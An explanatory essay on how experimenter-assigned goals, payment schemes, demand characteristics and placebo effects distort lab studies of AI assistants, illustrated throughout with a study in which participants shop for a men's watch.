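# Validity problems in lab studies of AI assistants when experimenters assign the goals

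## What it means for an experimenter to assign the goal

To learn how well an AI assistant serves its users, researchers often run controlled studies in which they recruit people, have them use the assistant and measure the results. In most of these studies, the researchers also decide what the participants will try to achieve. An assigned goal is one that the experimenter chooses and asks the participant to reach, and the task sheet is the written or pictured instructions that convey it. A self-chosen goal is one that the participant already had or picks for their own reasons. The distinction matters because the published conclusions are usually about ordinary users, who bring their own goals to an assistant.

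Suppose a study participant is told to use a chatbot to find a man's watch for under $200, while someone at home opens the same chatbot with a vague wish to get their father a present. Both might type "men's watches under $200" and receive the same five suggestions. The participant can pick any of the five and stop, since each one meets the instruction. The gift buyer may look at the list and remember that their father never takes off the watch he has, in which case the suggestions fit the request but don't help much. An assistant's alignment is how far it acts on what its user wants and would endorse, beyond the literal request. This includes whether it would find out about the father's watch, perhaps by asking. The participant's task gives it nothing similar to find out.

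### Degrees of assignment

Experimenters can vary how much of a goal they fix. The table lists arrangements from most to least fixed, using the present as an example.

| Degree of assignment | In the gift example | What the participant still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A question with a known answer | "Which of these five watches is the cheapest?" | How to reach the answer |
| A specified product | "Find a man's watch under $200" | Which acceptable watch to take |
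| A scenario to act out | "Your father turns 60 on Saturday and likes hiking. Find him a present" | How to play the part, and whatever the sheet leaves out |
| A topic to discuss | "Talk with the chatbot about presents for parents" | What to ask and when to stop |
| A task the participant submits | The participant names a present they need to buy | The goal itself, within a study |
| Unobserved everyday use | The gift buyer at home | Everything, including whether to use a chatbot |

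Some studies fit more than one row. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), researchers gave the same participants a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale, which has a solution, and a university concept to discuss with a chatbot until they felt they understood it. Only the participants could tell when they had reached that point. The order of the rows is also approximate. For *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), researchers took customer-service problems from a benchmark meant for simulated customers and turned them into task sheets for people. They removed instructions about how to behave, such as one telling a simulated customer to be mysterious and reveal little, but kept every objective required for success, such as exchanging a delivered item. Participants could choose their own wording, but their goal was as fixed as in the watch example.

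An experimenter can also assign part of the goal and let the participant choose the rest. The user study in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) randomly assigned each of 283 participants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, then let them pick a subject from a prepared list. The researchers hoped that participants who were familiar with their subject would be better proxies for people who really wanted to write about it. They probably are, but a choice from a list shows only which of the offered subjects a person prefers, and they might not otherwise have written about any of them.

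*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) let its 31 participants choose part of the goal. Each used commercial AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, for two of three tasks: planning a holiday to a place of their choice, making slides on a topic of their choice, or deciding how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers wanted tasks personal enough to bring out real preferences, and to some extent they succeeded. One participant complained that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, which the task sheet hadn't mentioned, or whether the room should overlook the pool or the plaza. However, participants who planned a holiday only produced an itinerary and did not take the trip.

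In *Conversations in Space* (2026), participants first did a guided task with a new chat interface, then used it for their own planning, programming and research for the rest of the five days. This is close to everyday use, except that they knew they were in a study and were paid €20. When people use an assistant outside a study, researchers have no direct knowledge of their goals. Kelly (2009), in *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users*, points out that search logs record what people did but leave their purpose unclear.

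### Why experimenters assign goals

Kelly says the basic reason for assigning tasks is control, because it creates conditions that a researcher can compare. People's own tasks differ in how specific they are, how much progress the person has already made, how much information exists, and how much the person knows about finding it. If one chatbot does better with a gift buyer than another does with someone disputing a tax bill, the difference may have nothing to do with the chatbots.

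*HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment, with no data yet, that illustrates the benefit of controlling the task. Participants will all work from the same product document with a live chatbot. The software will vary the length of the chatbot's answers (short, medium or long) and their language (for developers or for laypeople), and each participant will get one of the six combinations. Since the task stays constant, a difference between the groups in what they later remember would suggest that the wording of the answers caused it.

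Random assignment is often part of this argument, but an experimenter can assign people to chatbots at random even when everyone brings their own task, and in a large enough sample chance will spread the tasks evenly. Assigning goals reduces noise in a small sample and lets the experimenter assign the tasks themselves at random. When people bring their own tasks, the tasks depend on their expertise, with experts bringing expert problems.

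An assigned goal is also easier to score. Anyone can check whether an item is a man's watch and costs less than $200. The customer-service sheets in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* likewise came with a list of what the customer should accomplish and learn, such as the balance on a gift card. But only the buyer can judge whether the search for the father's present succeeded, and the buyer may not know until the birthday.

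Kelly reports an old criticism that people may lack the context to judge results for an assigned task and may not care about them. Many of the standard search topics in her field came from retired US intelligence analysts, and researchers then gave them to undergraduates. Some researchers offer a choice among several assigned tasks, and others write a short cover story that suits the participants. Economists would pay for results to create an induced value, a preference that exists because money depends on the outcome. These remedies make an assigned goal easier to adopt, but the goal still comes from the experimenter.

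### Four kinds of validity, with one watch

Suppose the researchers in the watch study compare chatbots A and B, and participants with A find a suitable watch in half the time. Whether this is worth knowing depends on several separate questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses terms from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell for these questions.

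A study has internal validity if its comparison shows cause and effect within the study itself. If people using chatbot A finish their shopping sooner, the chatbot may have saved them time, or they may have been quicker shoppers to begin with. Randomisation deals with that second possibility, but not with participants who consult another chatbot on the side or a company that updates its model halfway through. The guidelines list both as threats particular to AI trials.

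External validity is whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and measures. Chatbot A may be faster for watches but no better for shoes. It may also be faster for people who know what they want but slower for those who don't, such as the gift buyer.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. If the researchers report their timings as "helpfulness", a chatbot that always names the first watch it finds under $200 will look very helpful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of outcomes that cover only the part of performance that the model makes easier, and finding any watch at all is one such part. Kelly uses the term more narrowly, to mean agreement between a measure and other measures of the same thing. That is a weaker test, because two satisfaction questionnaires about the watch could agree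 perfectly and both fail to measure whether a father would wear it.

Ecological validity, as the term is now commonly used, is how closely a study's conditions resemble the conditions its conclusions are about. It is not one of the four kinds of validity in the Shadish, Cook and Campbell framework. A participant with fifteen minutes and someone else's shopping list is in a different position from a real gift buyer, who spends their own money, can take a week to choose, and will be there when their father opens the gift.

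### What Brunswik meant by ecological validity

Ecological validity once had a much narrower meaning, which bears directly on assigned goals. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who developed these ideas in the 1940s and 1950s, used the term for the correlation between a cue and the thing being judged. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain it with the case of an observer who guesses a stranger's age from cues such as hair colour, posture and clothing. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the stranger's true age. The correlation between the cue and the observer's guess is how much the observer uses the cue, and the correlation between the guess and the true age is how well the observer does. On this definition, ecological validity is a property of a cue and not of an experiment.

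Brunswik worried that experiments distort these correlations. In the rat experiments of his day, food might always lie behind a black door and never behind a white one, so that colour predicted food perfectly. Outside the laboratory, most cues are informative but not fully reliable. The watch study distorts a correlation in the same way. Among real shoppers, "under $200" is a fair but imperfect cue to what a person would spend, and some would pay $250 for the right watch. If the experimenter writes the budget on the task sheet and the participant copies it into the chat, the words match the goal every time. An assistant that takes words at face value will then do better than it would elsewhere, because the task sheet has increased the goal's legibility, meaning how easily an observer can tell what the person wants.

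Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers should first define the population of situations they want to draw conclusions about and then sample from it, as they would sample people. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, recount his complaint that psychologists had a "double standard" because they examined closely how a study had sampled its people but generalised freely to situations it had never sampled. Dhami and colleagues add that psychologists rarely sample people at random either. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily life for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. This produced a decent sample of 180 situations, all chosen by her own activity, but the study included only one person.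 Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that results generalise only to the circumstances a researcher has sampled.

Over the following decades psychologists conflated the two ideas and began to call whole experiments ecologically valid or invalid. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) object mainly to the vagueness that came with this change of meaning. Researchers seldom define the term or say how they judged a study by it, and "the real world" has no fixed properties to compare a laboratory with. The dispute predates the term. When the psychologist Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in puzzle boxes in the 1890s, his critic Wesley Mills called the situation unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not named anything concretely wrong with it. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this point. They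 want researchers to name the particular context they care about and then show how the experiment represents it.

Recent AI studies give some support to the objection. In *Promptile* (2026), 16 students read two humanities papers about the same novel, with 15 minutes for each. The researchers wrote that choosing a domain in which the students already commonly used chatbots "improved ecological validity". *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* used a coin puzzle to "ensure" ecological validity, on the grounds that students often use chatbots for problem-solving. Both claims are reasonable about the kind of activity, but they don't address whether any participant wanted to understand the novel or weigh the coins.

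An older definition from the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, quoted by Holleman and colleagues, describes the gap better. He considered a study ecologically valid to the extent that the participants' environment had the properties the investigator assumed it had. A study can meet this standard in a laboratory or fail it in a living room. The watch study fails it if the investigators wrongly assume that participants care which watch they end up with.

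Researchers need not all return to Brunswik's programme of representative design. The perception psychologist James Gibson called it "an onerous demand", and Dhami and colleagues, who favour it, advise using judgement rather than a fixed rule to decide when it is needed. To apply it to chatbots, researchers would first have to define the population of situations. Using "ecological validity" in its modern sense does little harm so long as a writer says which study conditions resemble which conditions outside the study.

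### Five faults in research on language interfaces

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied the modern sense of ecological validity to software that people operate in ordinary language. They define it as the degree to which findings carry over to naturally occurring situations, and treat it as a special case of external validity. In their view, good research starts with a group of people who would benefit from such an interface for some task. Researchers collect conversations between these people and a human who plays the machine, train a model on the conversations, and then ask people from the same group how satisfied they are with it. The paper describes five ways in which the benchmarks of the time departed from this procedure.

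Two of the five faults concern the form of the exchange. Some benchmarks used synthetic language generated by a small grammar ("open the yellow door, then go to the key behind you"). Others allowed only a single turn, even when the questions came from real search engine users. People seeking information tend to ask a series of questions, and in one small collection of such conversations, 36% of the questions depended on what had come before. A study with a live chatbot avoids both faults fairly easily.

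The remaining three faults are still common. One is the use of artificial tasks, which don't resemble anything people would use the interface for. An example is a game where the player asks yes-or-no questions to locate a hidden object in a picture. De Vries and colleagues accept that such games can help with new ideas about learning methods, but they doubt that small improvements on them will ever reach an application. Another fault is failing to involve prospective users. A well-known collection of over 750,000 questions about images was partly motivated by the needs of blind people, but the questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a "smart robot". When other researchers collected questions from blind people, the questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required the system to read text in the picture.

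The last fault, scripts and priming, comes from the task sheet itself. For a large set of booking dialogues, participants read that their restaurant "should serve chinese food and should be in the south". One of them typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where de Vries and colleagues suggest most people would say "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also fixed in advance what would happen if a booking failed, so no hotel search took more than two attempts.

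The paper argues from examples and does not measure how much each fault matters. It acknowledges that a benchmark often has several faults at once and that these are hard to disentangle. Even its best evidence, the comparison with blind users, varies the people, their reasons for asking and the quality of the photographs together.

### Separating the goal from its usual company

Studies of assistants have the same problem. The participant with the watch sheet is probably also a student or a paid crowd worker, has little time, and is using an unfamiliar interface that records every keystroke. Any of these conditions could change behaviour, whatever the person's goal. People may act differently simply because they know someone is observing them, which Kelly calls reactivity. They may also respond to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what the experimenter wants.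 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unusual samples, short artificial tasks and settings unlike those of deployment as separate threats to external validity.

In practice, too, a researcher can change the participants, the setting or the goal and leave the others alone. An experimenter could stop shoppers in a department store and hand them the watch sheet. The people and the place would be right, but the goal would still be assigned. Or students could come to a laboratory with a present they really need to buy. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* is closer to the second arrangement, since participants chose their own holiday and then had 20 minutes to plan it over a video call, thinking aloud while an interviewer questioned them. In *Conversations in Space*, participants had their own goals, more time and some practice with the interface once the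 guided task ended, so the goal is only one possible cause of any change in their behaviour.

A cleaner test would keep the people, time limit and surroundings the same and vary only where the goal came from. Results could still differ because the goals people bring may be harder or vaguer than the ones experimenters write. An experimenter could avoid this problem by writing down one participant's own goal and giving it to another as a task sheet. For example, one participant might be looking for a present for their father, and a stranger is told to find one for a father of the same age and tastes. Both pursue the same stated goal, but the stranger has only the sheet to judge the suggestions by.

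## How participants take up a goal they are given

Participants take up an assigned goal only if they agree to it, work out what would count as success, and have some reason to keep trying when the work becomes dull. Someone asked to find a present for a stranger's father may understand the task sheet and still not care which present they find. Participants may keep trying for money, to help the researcher, or because the task interests them. Each of these reasons leads them to want something slightly different, which affects how good an assistant looks when they use it.

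### Paying people to want something

Economists have the most exact account of how to give a person a goal. In 1976 Vernon Smith published the theory behind induced values, the preferences that experimenters create with money. Smith studied markets, and to judge whether a market works well, a researcher needs to know what the buyers and sellers want. In ordinary trade they keep that to themselves, so Smith assigned them preferences.

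Cox and Sadiraj describe the usual procedure in *Incentives*. The experimenter tells each buyer how much a unit of an abstract commodity is worth to them, and tells each seller how much a unit costs. If a buyer with value V and a seller with cost C trade at a price P, the experimenter pays the buyer V − P and the seller P − C. With a value of $10, a cost of $6 and a price of $7, the buyer earns $3 and the seller $1. The participants have no use for the commodity, but the payment gives the buyer a reason to look for a low price. Smith writes that without the right to payment, a participant would have no more motive to buy than an investor offered Chrysler stock with no claim on the company's earnings.

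The method can work very well. The experimenter sets every value and cost, and so can calculate the largest total gain possible from trading. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers make open bids and offers, traders capture close to 100% of that gain within a few repetitions.

Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* lists the conditions Smith set out in 1982. Participants must always prefer more of the reward to less (nonsatiation). The reward must depend on what they do, in a way they understand (saliency). It must be large enough to outweigh their other motives, such as avoiding effort (dominance). Each participant should also know only their own payments, so that envy and generosity don't interfere (privacy). Smith's last precept, parallelism, is that laboratory results carry over to other settings (external validity). Researchers who only want to test a theory in the abstract don't need it.

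Let M(a) be the money that an action *a* earns, and u(M) the participant's satisfaction with that money. Nonsatiation means that u always rises with M, so the action that earns the most is also the one the participant likes best, whatever the exact shape of u. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to know how much each person cares about a dollar. But this reasoning assumes that the actions themselves are no burden to the participant, and using a chatbot carefully takes effort.

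### When finishing quickly becomes the goal

A fixed fee for taking part is not salient, because participants receive it whatever they do. Suppose a study pays $5 to find a man's watch that costs less than $200 and is waterproof to 100 metres. The chatbot suggests one immediately. A participant can accept it, which takes 2 minutes and gives a correct answer 60% of the time, or first check the details on the shop's own page, which takes 10 minutes in total and gives a correct answer 95% of the time. If participants value their time at 20 cents a minute, their average gain from each option is as follows.

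| Payment | Accept the first watch | Check it first |
|---|---|---|
| $5 flat fee | $5.00 − $0.40 = $4.60 | $5.00 − $2.00 = $3.00 |
| $5 plus $1 if correct | $4.60 + $0.60 = $5.20 | $3.00 + $0.95 = $3.95 |
| $5 plus $6 if correct | $4.60 + $3.60 = $8.20 | $3.00 + $5.70 = $8.70 |

With the flat fee, a participant does $1.60 better by accepting the first watch than by checking it, whether or not it is waterproof. So although the assigned goal is to find a waterproof watch, the participant's real goal is to finish quickly. A $1 bonus for a correct answer is salient, because it depends on the answer, but it isn't dominant, because checking takes $1.60 worth of time and raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 35 percentage points, which is worth 35 cents. The bonus would have to exceed about $4.57 to make accuracy worth pursuing.

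Cox and Sadiraj describe this as a gap between two decision problems. The experimenter wants to know what participants would choose if they didn't mind the effort. Participants take the effort into account when they choose, and the experimenter can't correct for this afterwards because nobody else can observe how much they mind it. This complicates research on assistants, whose main selling point is that they save effort. A participant may take the chatbot's first suggestion because they trust the chatbot or just because they want to leave, and the chat log will look the same in both cases.

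Larger payments don't consistently improve performance. Cox and Sadiraj cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth of 74 studies, of which 22 found that incentives improved average performance, 28 found no effect and 9 found that they worsened it. A later review by Hertwig and Ortmann found improvements mainly in studies of judgements and decisions, so payments may help with tasks like checking a watch. Paying more also does little to help participants who have unknowingly misunderstood the task, though practice may help them.

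People can behave very differently when the stakes are larger. In one set of experiments that Cox and Sadiraj describe, three players took turns either ending a game and collecting, or passing and letting the possible winnings grow. When the top prize was $25.60, only 2.6% of exits came at the first opportunity. When it was $2,560, 72% of exits in the last fifteen rounds came at the first opportunity. Someone about to spend $200 of their own money may likewise treat a chatbot's advice differently from a participant with a dollar at stake.

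Even a generous bonus makes participants want only what the scoring rule covers. Smith could induce a complete preference because his commodity was abstract and payment was the only reason to want it. A present has other qualities that matter to the buyer. If the experimenter offered the stranger $50 for choosing a watch the father likes, the stranger would care about the father's opinion but wouldn't know any more about him.

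### The participant who wants to help

Martin Orne wanted to test whether hypnotists have more control over people than ordinary experimenters do, so he looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) reports that he had difficulty finding one. On the flat-fee calculation, participants should instead do as little as they can get away with.

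Orne gave participants a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. Orne then added a pile of cards for participants to consult after each sheet. Every card told them to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. People still continued for several hours, with few errors and little loss of speed. When he asked them afterwards, they said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

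In a smaller demonstration, Orne's team asked acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who were asked as a favour typically replied "Why?", while those who had first agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically replied "Where?"

Orne called this work "highly informal", and each group had three or four people. It also doesn't test the flat-fee calculation directly, because participants couldn't leave sooner by adding faster. They could have slowed down, but mostly didn't. The wish to help is probably weaker in an online study, where participants never meet the researcher and can collect the fee as soon as they submit an answer. In a supervised session, a participant may keep rephrasing a request to a useless chatbot for the full fifteen minutes, while the gift buyer at home would have closed the tab after two.

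Orne thought that participants shared the researcher's hope that the study would contribute to science, and wanted to be a "good subject". Many asked at the end whether they had ruined the experiment. He argued that participants want not only to do the task well but also to confirm the hypothesis, as far as they can guess it. They guess from the demand characteristics, which include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If they take the same test before and after a treatment, they will realise that the researcher expects a change. They can infer much the same when they do one task alone and a similar one with a new AI assistant.

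Orne believed that most people respond to such cues without being fully aware of it, rather than faking deliberately, and that the most powerful cues convey the study's purpose effectively without making it obvious. Participants who see exactly what the researcher hopes for may shift their responses in the opposite direction in an effort to be honest. These cues can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

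Orne's most careful test concerned sensory deprivation, in which researchers isolate people from sights and sounds to study the effects. He suspected that the release forms, medical screening and "panic button" caused some of the reported symptoms. He and a colleague had people spend four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, without any sensory deprivation. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. A control group of 10 had no button and were told they were controls for a sensory deprivation experiment. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the direction Orne predicted, and 6 of those differences passed a lenient significance test. The combined result was much stronger than chance would explain (p = .001), showing that the participants had reacted to what the experiment appeared to be.

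Researchers often ask participants afterwards whether they guessed the hypothesis. Orne warned that this can lead to a "pact of ignorance", in which the participant doesn't admit it for fear of spoiling the data and the researcher doesn't press for fear of losing the data. He suggested describing the procedure to people who will not take part and asking them what the study is meant to show and how they would respond. A team comparing a new chatbot with another system could do this with little effort. If people who have used neither system predict the ratings that participants gave, cues about the study's purpose are a plausible but unproven explanation for those ratings.

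### How large the effects are

Recent work suggests that demand effects are small on average and hard to predict in any given case. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. These cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. At that average, a random person who received the cue would respond more in line with the hypothesis than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the cue made no difference. But another effect would probably fall between −0.46, a moderate shift against the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large shift towards it, so the average is of little use for correcting any particular study.

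Some large online experiments, however, found no evidence that participants behave differently when they learn about the hypothesis. Jonathan Mummolo and Peterson reran five well-known political science survey experiments and gave randomly chosen participants either a hint about the purpose or the hypothesis itself. *Can Humans Detect AI* (2026) cites their finding that, among over 12,000 participants, knowing the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports preregistered tests with 2,254 participants, in which cues about the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not how they behaved.

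The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measure the risk within a single study by deliberately inducing demand, pressing some participants to give a higher answer and others a lower one. The answer people would give without any pressure should lie between the two. If open pressure barely changes the answers, accidental cues can't have changed them much. The team tried this with 19,000 participants in seven online experiments, according to the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects*.

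These online studies mostly asked people to answer survey questions or divide money. Studies of computer systems also measure how well people perform, and *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) shows that demand can affect performance too, although researchers have tended to assume it doesn't. Participants were led to believe that they were evaluating a research-based keyboard, and this belief alone improved their typing and their ratings of the experience. In a second study, people read about an experiment on a virtual-reality illusion and gave the answers its hypothesis predicted, without having experienced the illusion.

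In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), four participants tried the researchers' new prompting assistant and a comparison condition. The researchers acknowledge the risk of demand effects and took sensible precautions. Participants scored the output against the printed task brief before discussing it with anyone, and filled in the questionnaires alone. The researchers also argue that a wish to please could not plausibly explain the behaviour counts, the blind ratings of completeness or the brain recordings. They may be right about the brain recordings, but the other two measures are less secure, because participants who try harder with the system they believe in will do more and produce more complete work, which a blind rater will score higher.

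A related problem is the placebo effect, in which people benefit from a system because they believe it helps. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles, in some cases believing that an adaptive AI was supporting them when there was none. The belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and participants with higher expectations solved more puzzles. That correlation doesn't show that the belief improved performance, since good puzzle solvers may expect to do well.

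Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested for an effect on performance more directly in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. Each of 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, across 400 trials. For half the trials, they believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels. Some had read that the system improved performance, and others that it was unreliable and made performance worse. Whichever description they had read, participants did slightly better on average when they believed the sham AI was active, and they appeared to take in information faster. Even those warned that it would make them worse expected it to help, and so did people given the same warning in an online follow-up with 95 participants. Describing an AI cautiously on the task sheet may therefore do little to lower participants' expectations.

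People also hope AI will help them outside the laboratory, so part of the placebo effect occurs in ordinary use too. The effect matters most when a study compares using an assistant with using none. If both groups use a chatbot and neither can tell which is the new one, expectations should affect both groups about equally.

The survey and keyboard results may differ partly because demand affects behaviour only when several conditions are met. *Can Humans Detect AI* describes a framework in which participants must be aware of the hypothesis, be motivated to comply with it, and have a strategy for doing so. Someone who completes one version of a survey can't easily tell which answer would support the hypothesis, but someone who uses an ordinary interface and then the researchers' own can guess which is meant to do better and help it by trying a little harder. *A systematic review and meta-analysis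 of text entry studies*, which covers experiments from 1990 to 2024, finds that the new interface usually beats the baseline on typing speed, by a very large average of 1.68 standard deviations. Good engineering and selective publication could account for most of that difference, but most participants could probably tell which interface was new.

### Why a good reason may be enough

In work psychology, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory rests on decades of experiments in which people given specific, difficult goals outperformed people given easy goals or told to do their best. Someone asked to list 12 possible presents in ten minutes, for example, will usually list more than someone asked to list as many as they can. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) summarise the proposed reasons in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*: a clear goal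 directs people's attention, increases their effort, helps them persist and prompts them to look for better methods. They cite an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations for goal-setting programmes aimed at changing behaviour.

Goal-setting theory requires people to be committed to the goal, and psychologists disagreed about whether people commit to goals that someone else has set. Latham argued that taking part in setting a goal made little difference to commitment or performance. Miriam Erez argued that it made a substantial difference, and both had supporting studies. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, recounts how they settled the disagreement by reviewing each other's studies and then designing new experiments together, with Locke as mediator.

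In results published in 1988, Erez, Latham and a third researcher traced the disagreement between Erez and Latham largely to how each side had assigned goals. Erez had told participants their goal curtly, while Latham had also explained the reason for it. People who were given a reason for an assigned goal performed about as well as those who had helped to set it, while people who were curtly assigned a goal did worse.

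This suggests that experimenters in a chatbot study could do more than give a curt instruction such as "Find a man's watch under $200." If they also explained why the task matters and why the limit is $200, participants might work as hard as if they and the experimenter had agreed on the task together. The cover stories that some search researchers write may help for the same reason, apart from any realism they add. But the 1988 experiments compared two ways of introducing a goal in a study, and neither group came with a goal of its own.

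*Good scholarship, goal setting, and scholars gone wild*, a reply to Locke and Latham, compares goal setting to a potent medication, with real benefits and systematic harms. One worry is that people given a specific goal neglect whatever it leaves out. A participant told to find a waterproof watch under $200 may concentrate on those two requirements and overlook an ugly design that a real buyer would notice.

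### What choice adds

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, gives more weight to where a goal comes from. It holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others, and that meeting these needs strengthens intrinsic motivation, the inclination to do something for its own sake, while feeling controlled weakens it. Letting people choose is the most obvious way to support autonomy, so the theory predicts that choice will improve motivation and performance.

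Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, tested the prediction by combining 41 studies. In a classic example, participants either picked three of six puzzles or worked on three that the experimenter had picked. Those who had chosen spent more time on puzzles in a later free period. Across the studies, choice raised intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations and also improved effort, performance and sense of competence.

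Individual results varied, however. In one experiment, students who could choose between a crossword and an essay put in less effort than students who couldn't. In two others, students without a choice wrote better essays. Patall and colleagues also discuss the theory that choosing is tiring and uses up self-control. They also discuss the finding that students were more likely to write an optional essay when offered 6 topics than when offered 30.

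Choice increased intrinsic motivation more for children than for adults, when no reward followed, and when the comparison group was under especially tight control. Participants in a typical AI study are paid adults who receive a neutrally worded task sheet, so letting them choose their tasks would probably help less than it did on average.

Choices irrelevant to the content of the task also had a stronger effect than choices between activities, which is hard to explain if choice works mainly by letting people pursue what they care about. Participants might therefore become keener if they could pick the chatbot's name or the colour of the screen, even though the experimenter still assigned their goal. Better motivation in a study that offers choices is thus weak evidence that participants have found goals of their own.

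The effect was also larger in "yoked" designs, in which each control participant is given what a participant in the choice group picked. Since both do the same task, a difference between them must come from the choosing. An experiment could apply the same logic to a goal that began outside the laboratory by assigning one person's own search for a gift to a stranger as well.

### Whose reasons they are

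People don't always want the goals they choose. In the late 1990s the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot introduced self-concordance, which is how well a goal fits a person's own interests and values. To measure it, they asked people why they were pursuing a goal, added up the reasons that came from interest or conviction, and subtracted those that came from pressure or guilt. People with more self-concordant goals tended to sustain their effort longer and make more progress. This evidence is correlational, and people may also find it easier to like goals that are going well.

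A recent trial with an AI coach did not find the same link between self-concordance and progress. Schimpf and colleagues asked employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month, after a conversation with a chatbot, after a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. They randomised 517 people and analysed the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. The chatbot group reported more progress than the group with no help, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. Feeling accountable did predict progress, and the chatbot increased accountability by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the questionnaire.

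The researchers point out that everyone in the trial chose their own goals, which left little room for the chatbot to improve the fit, and that two weeks may be too short for fit to matter. The trial therefore can't show how people would treat goals that someone else had picked. Participants with assigned goals may also be affected by accountability. If they know that a researcher will look at their answers, they are accountable to someone, as few people shopping at home are, and may work steadily towards finding a watch they have no interest in.

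These self-chosen goals had an average self-concordance score of only 1.9 on a scale from −8 to +8. People set themselves plenty of goals out of duty. The gift buyer may be shopping out of guilt because they forgot last year, and many people use an assistant at work for tasks that a manager gave them. Assigned goals in a study differ from these in who set them and what depends on them, but not all ordinary users are pursuing something they feel strongly about.

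### Performance now and interest later

Goal-setting and self-determination researchers often seem to disagree about whether assigned goals work, largely because they measure different outcomes. Goal-setting experiments typically measure how much people accomplish on a clear task during the session. Many self-determination experiments measure whether people return to the task when they no longer have to, or how interesting they say it was. A participant assigned to find a watch can do so as efficiently as anyone and still have no interest in watches afterward.

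Payment shows the same split. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) covers 128 studies and finds that rewards reduced people's willingness to continue a task by choice. Rewards for taking part lowered it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing the task by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Rewards had a smaller effect, or none, on how interesting people said the task was. So the bonus that makes a participant check the watch today may also make them less inclined to explore the chatbot once the bonus has stopped. An economist who wants accurate answers in one session can reasonably accept that drawback, but a researcher who wants to know whether people will keep using an assistant can't.

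The kind of performance being measured also matters. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a review of four decades of research, finds that incentives better predict the quantity of people's work, while intrinsic motivation better predicts its quality. Counting the watches a participant finds in ten minutes therefore favours an assigned, paid goal. Judging how thoughtfully the participant chose among them would be a harder test, and closer to what the gift buyer needs help with.

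### Which way the results lean

If the watch researchers had built a new chatbot and were comparing it with an ordinary search engine, each source of motivation would bias their results in a different direction.

| Influence on participants | What they tend to do | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee | Accept the first answer that looks adequate | Favours fast answers and leaves errors undiscovered |
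| A large bonus for accuracy | Check whatever the scoring covers | Understates the harm from wrong answers, if ordinary users check less |
| A wish to be a good participant | Persist with a tool that isn't helping | Overstates how many users would finish |
| Belief that the new system should win | Try harder with it and rate it higher | Favours the new system |
| A specific target, given with a reason | Work steadily towards it | Overstates performance for users with vague aims |
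| No stake in the result after the session | Let flaws pass if the task sheet doesn't mention them | Overstates satisfaction with literal answers |

Some of these influences work against each other. A flat fee shortens the session and a wish to help lengthens it, so the average time could look normal even if some participants rush and others persist. Rushing is probably more likely online, and dutiful persistence in a supervised room. No study described here compares these influences in people using an AI assistant, so the table shows the direction of each influence but not its size.

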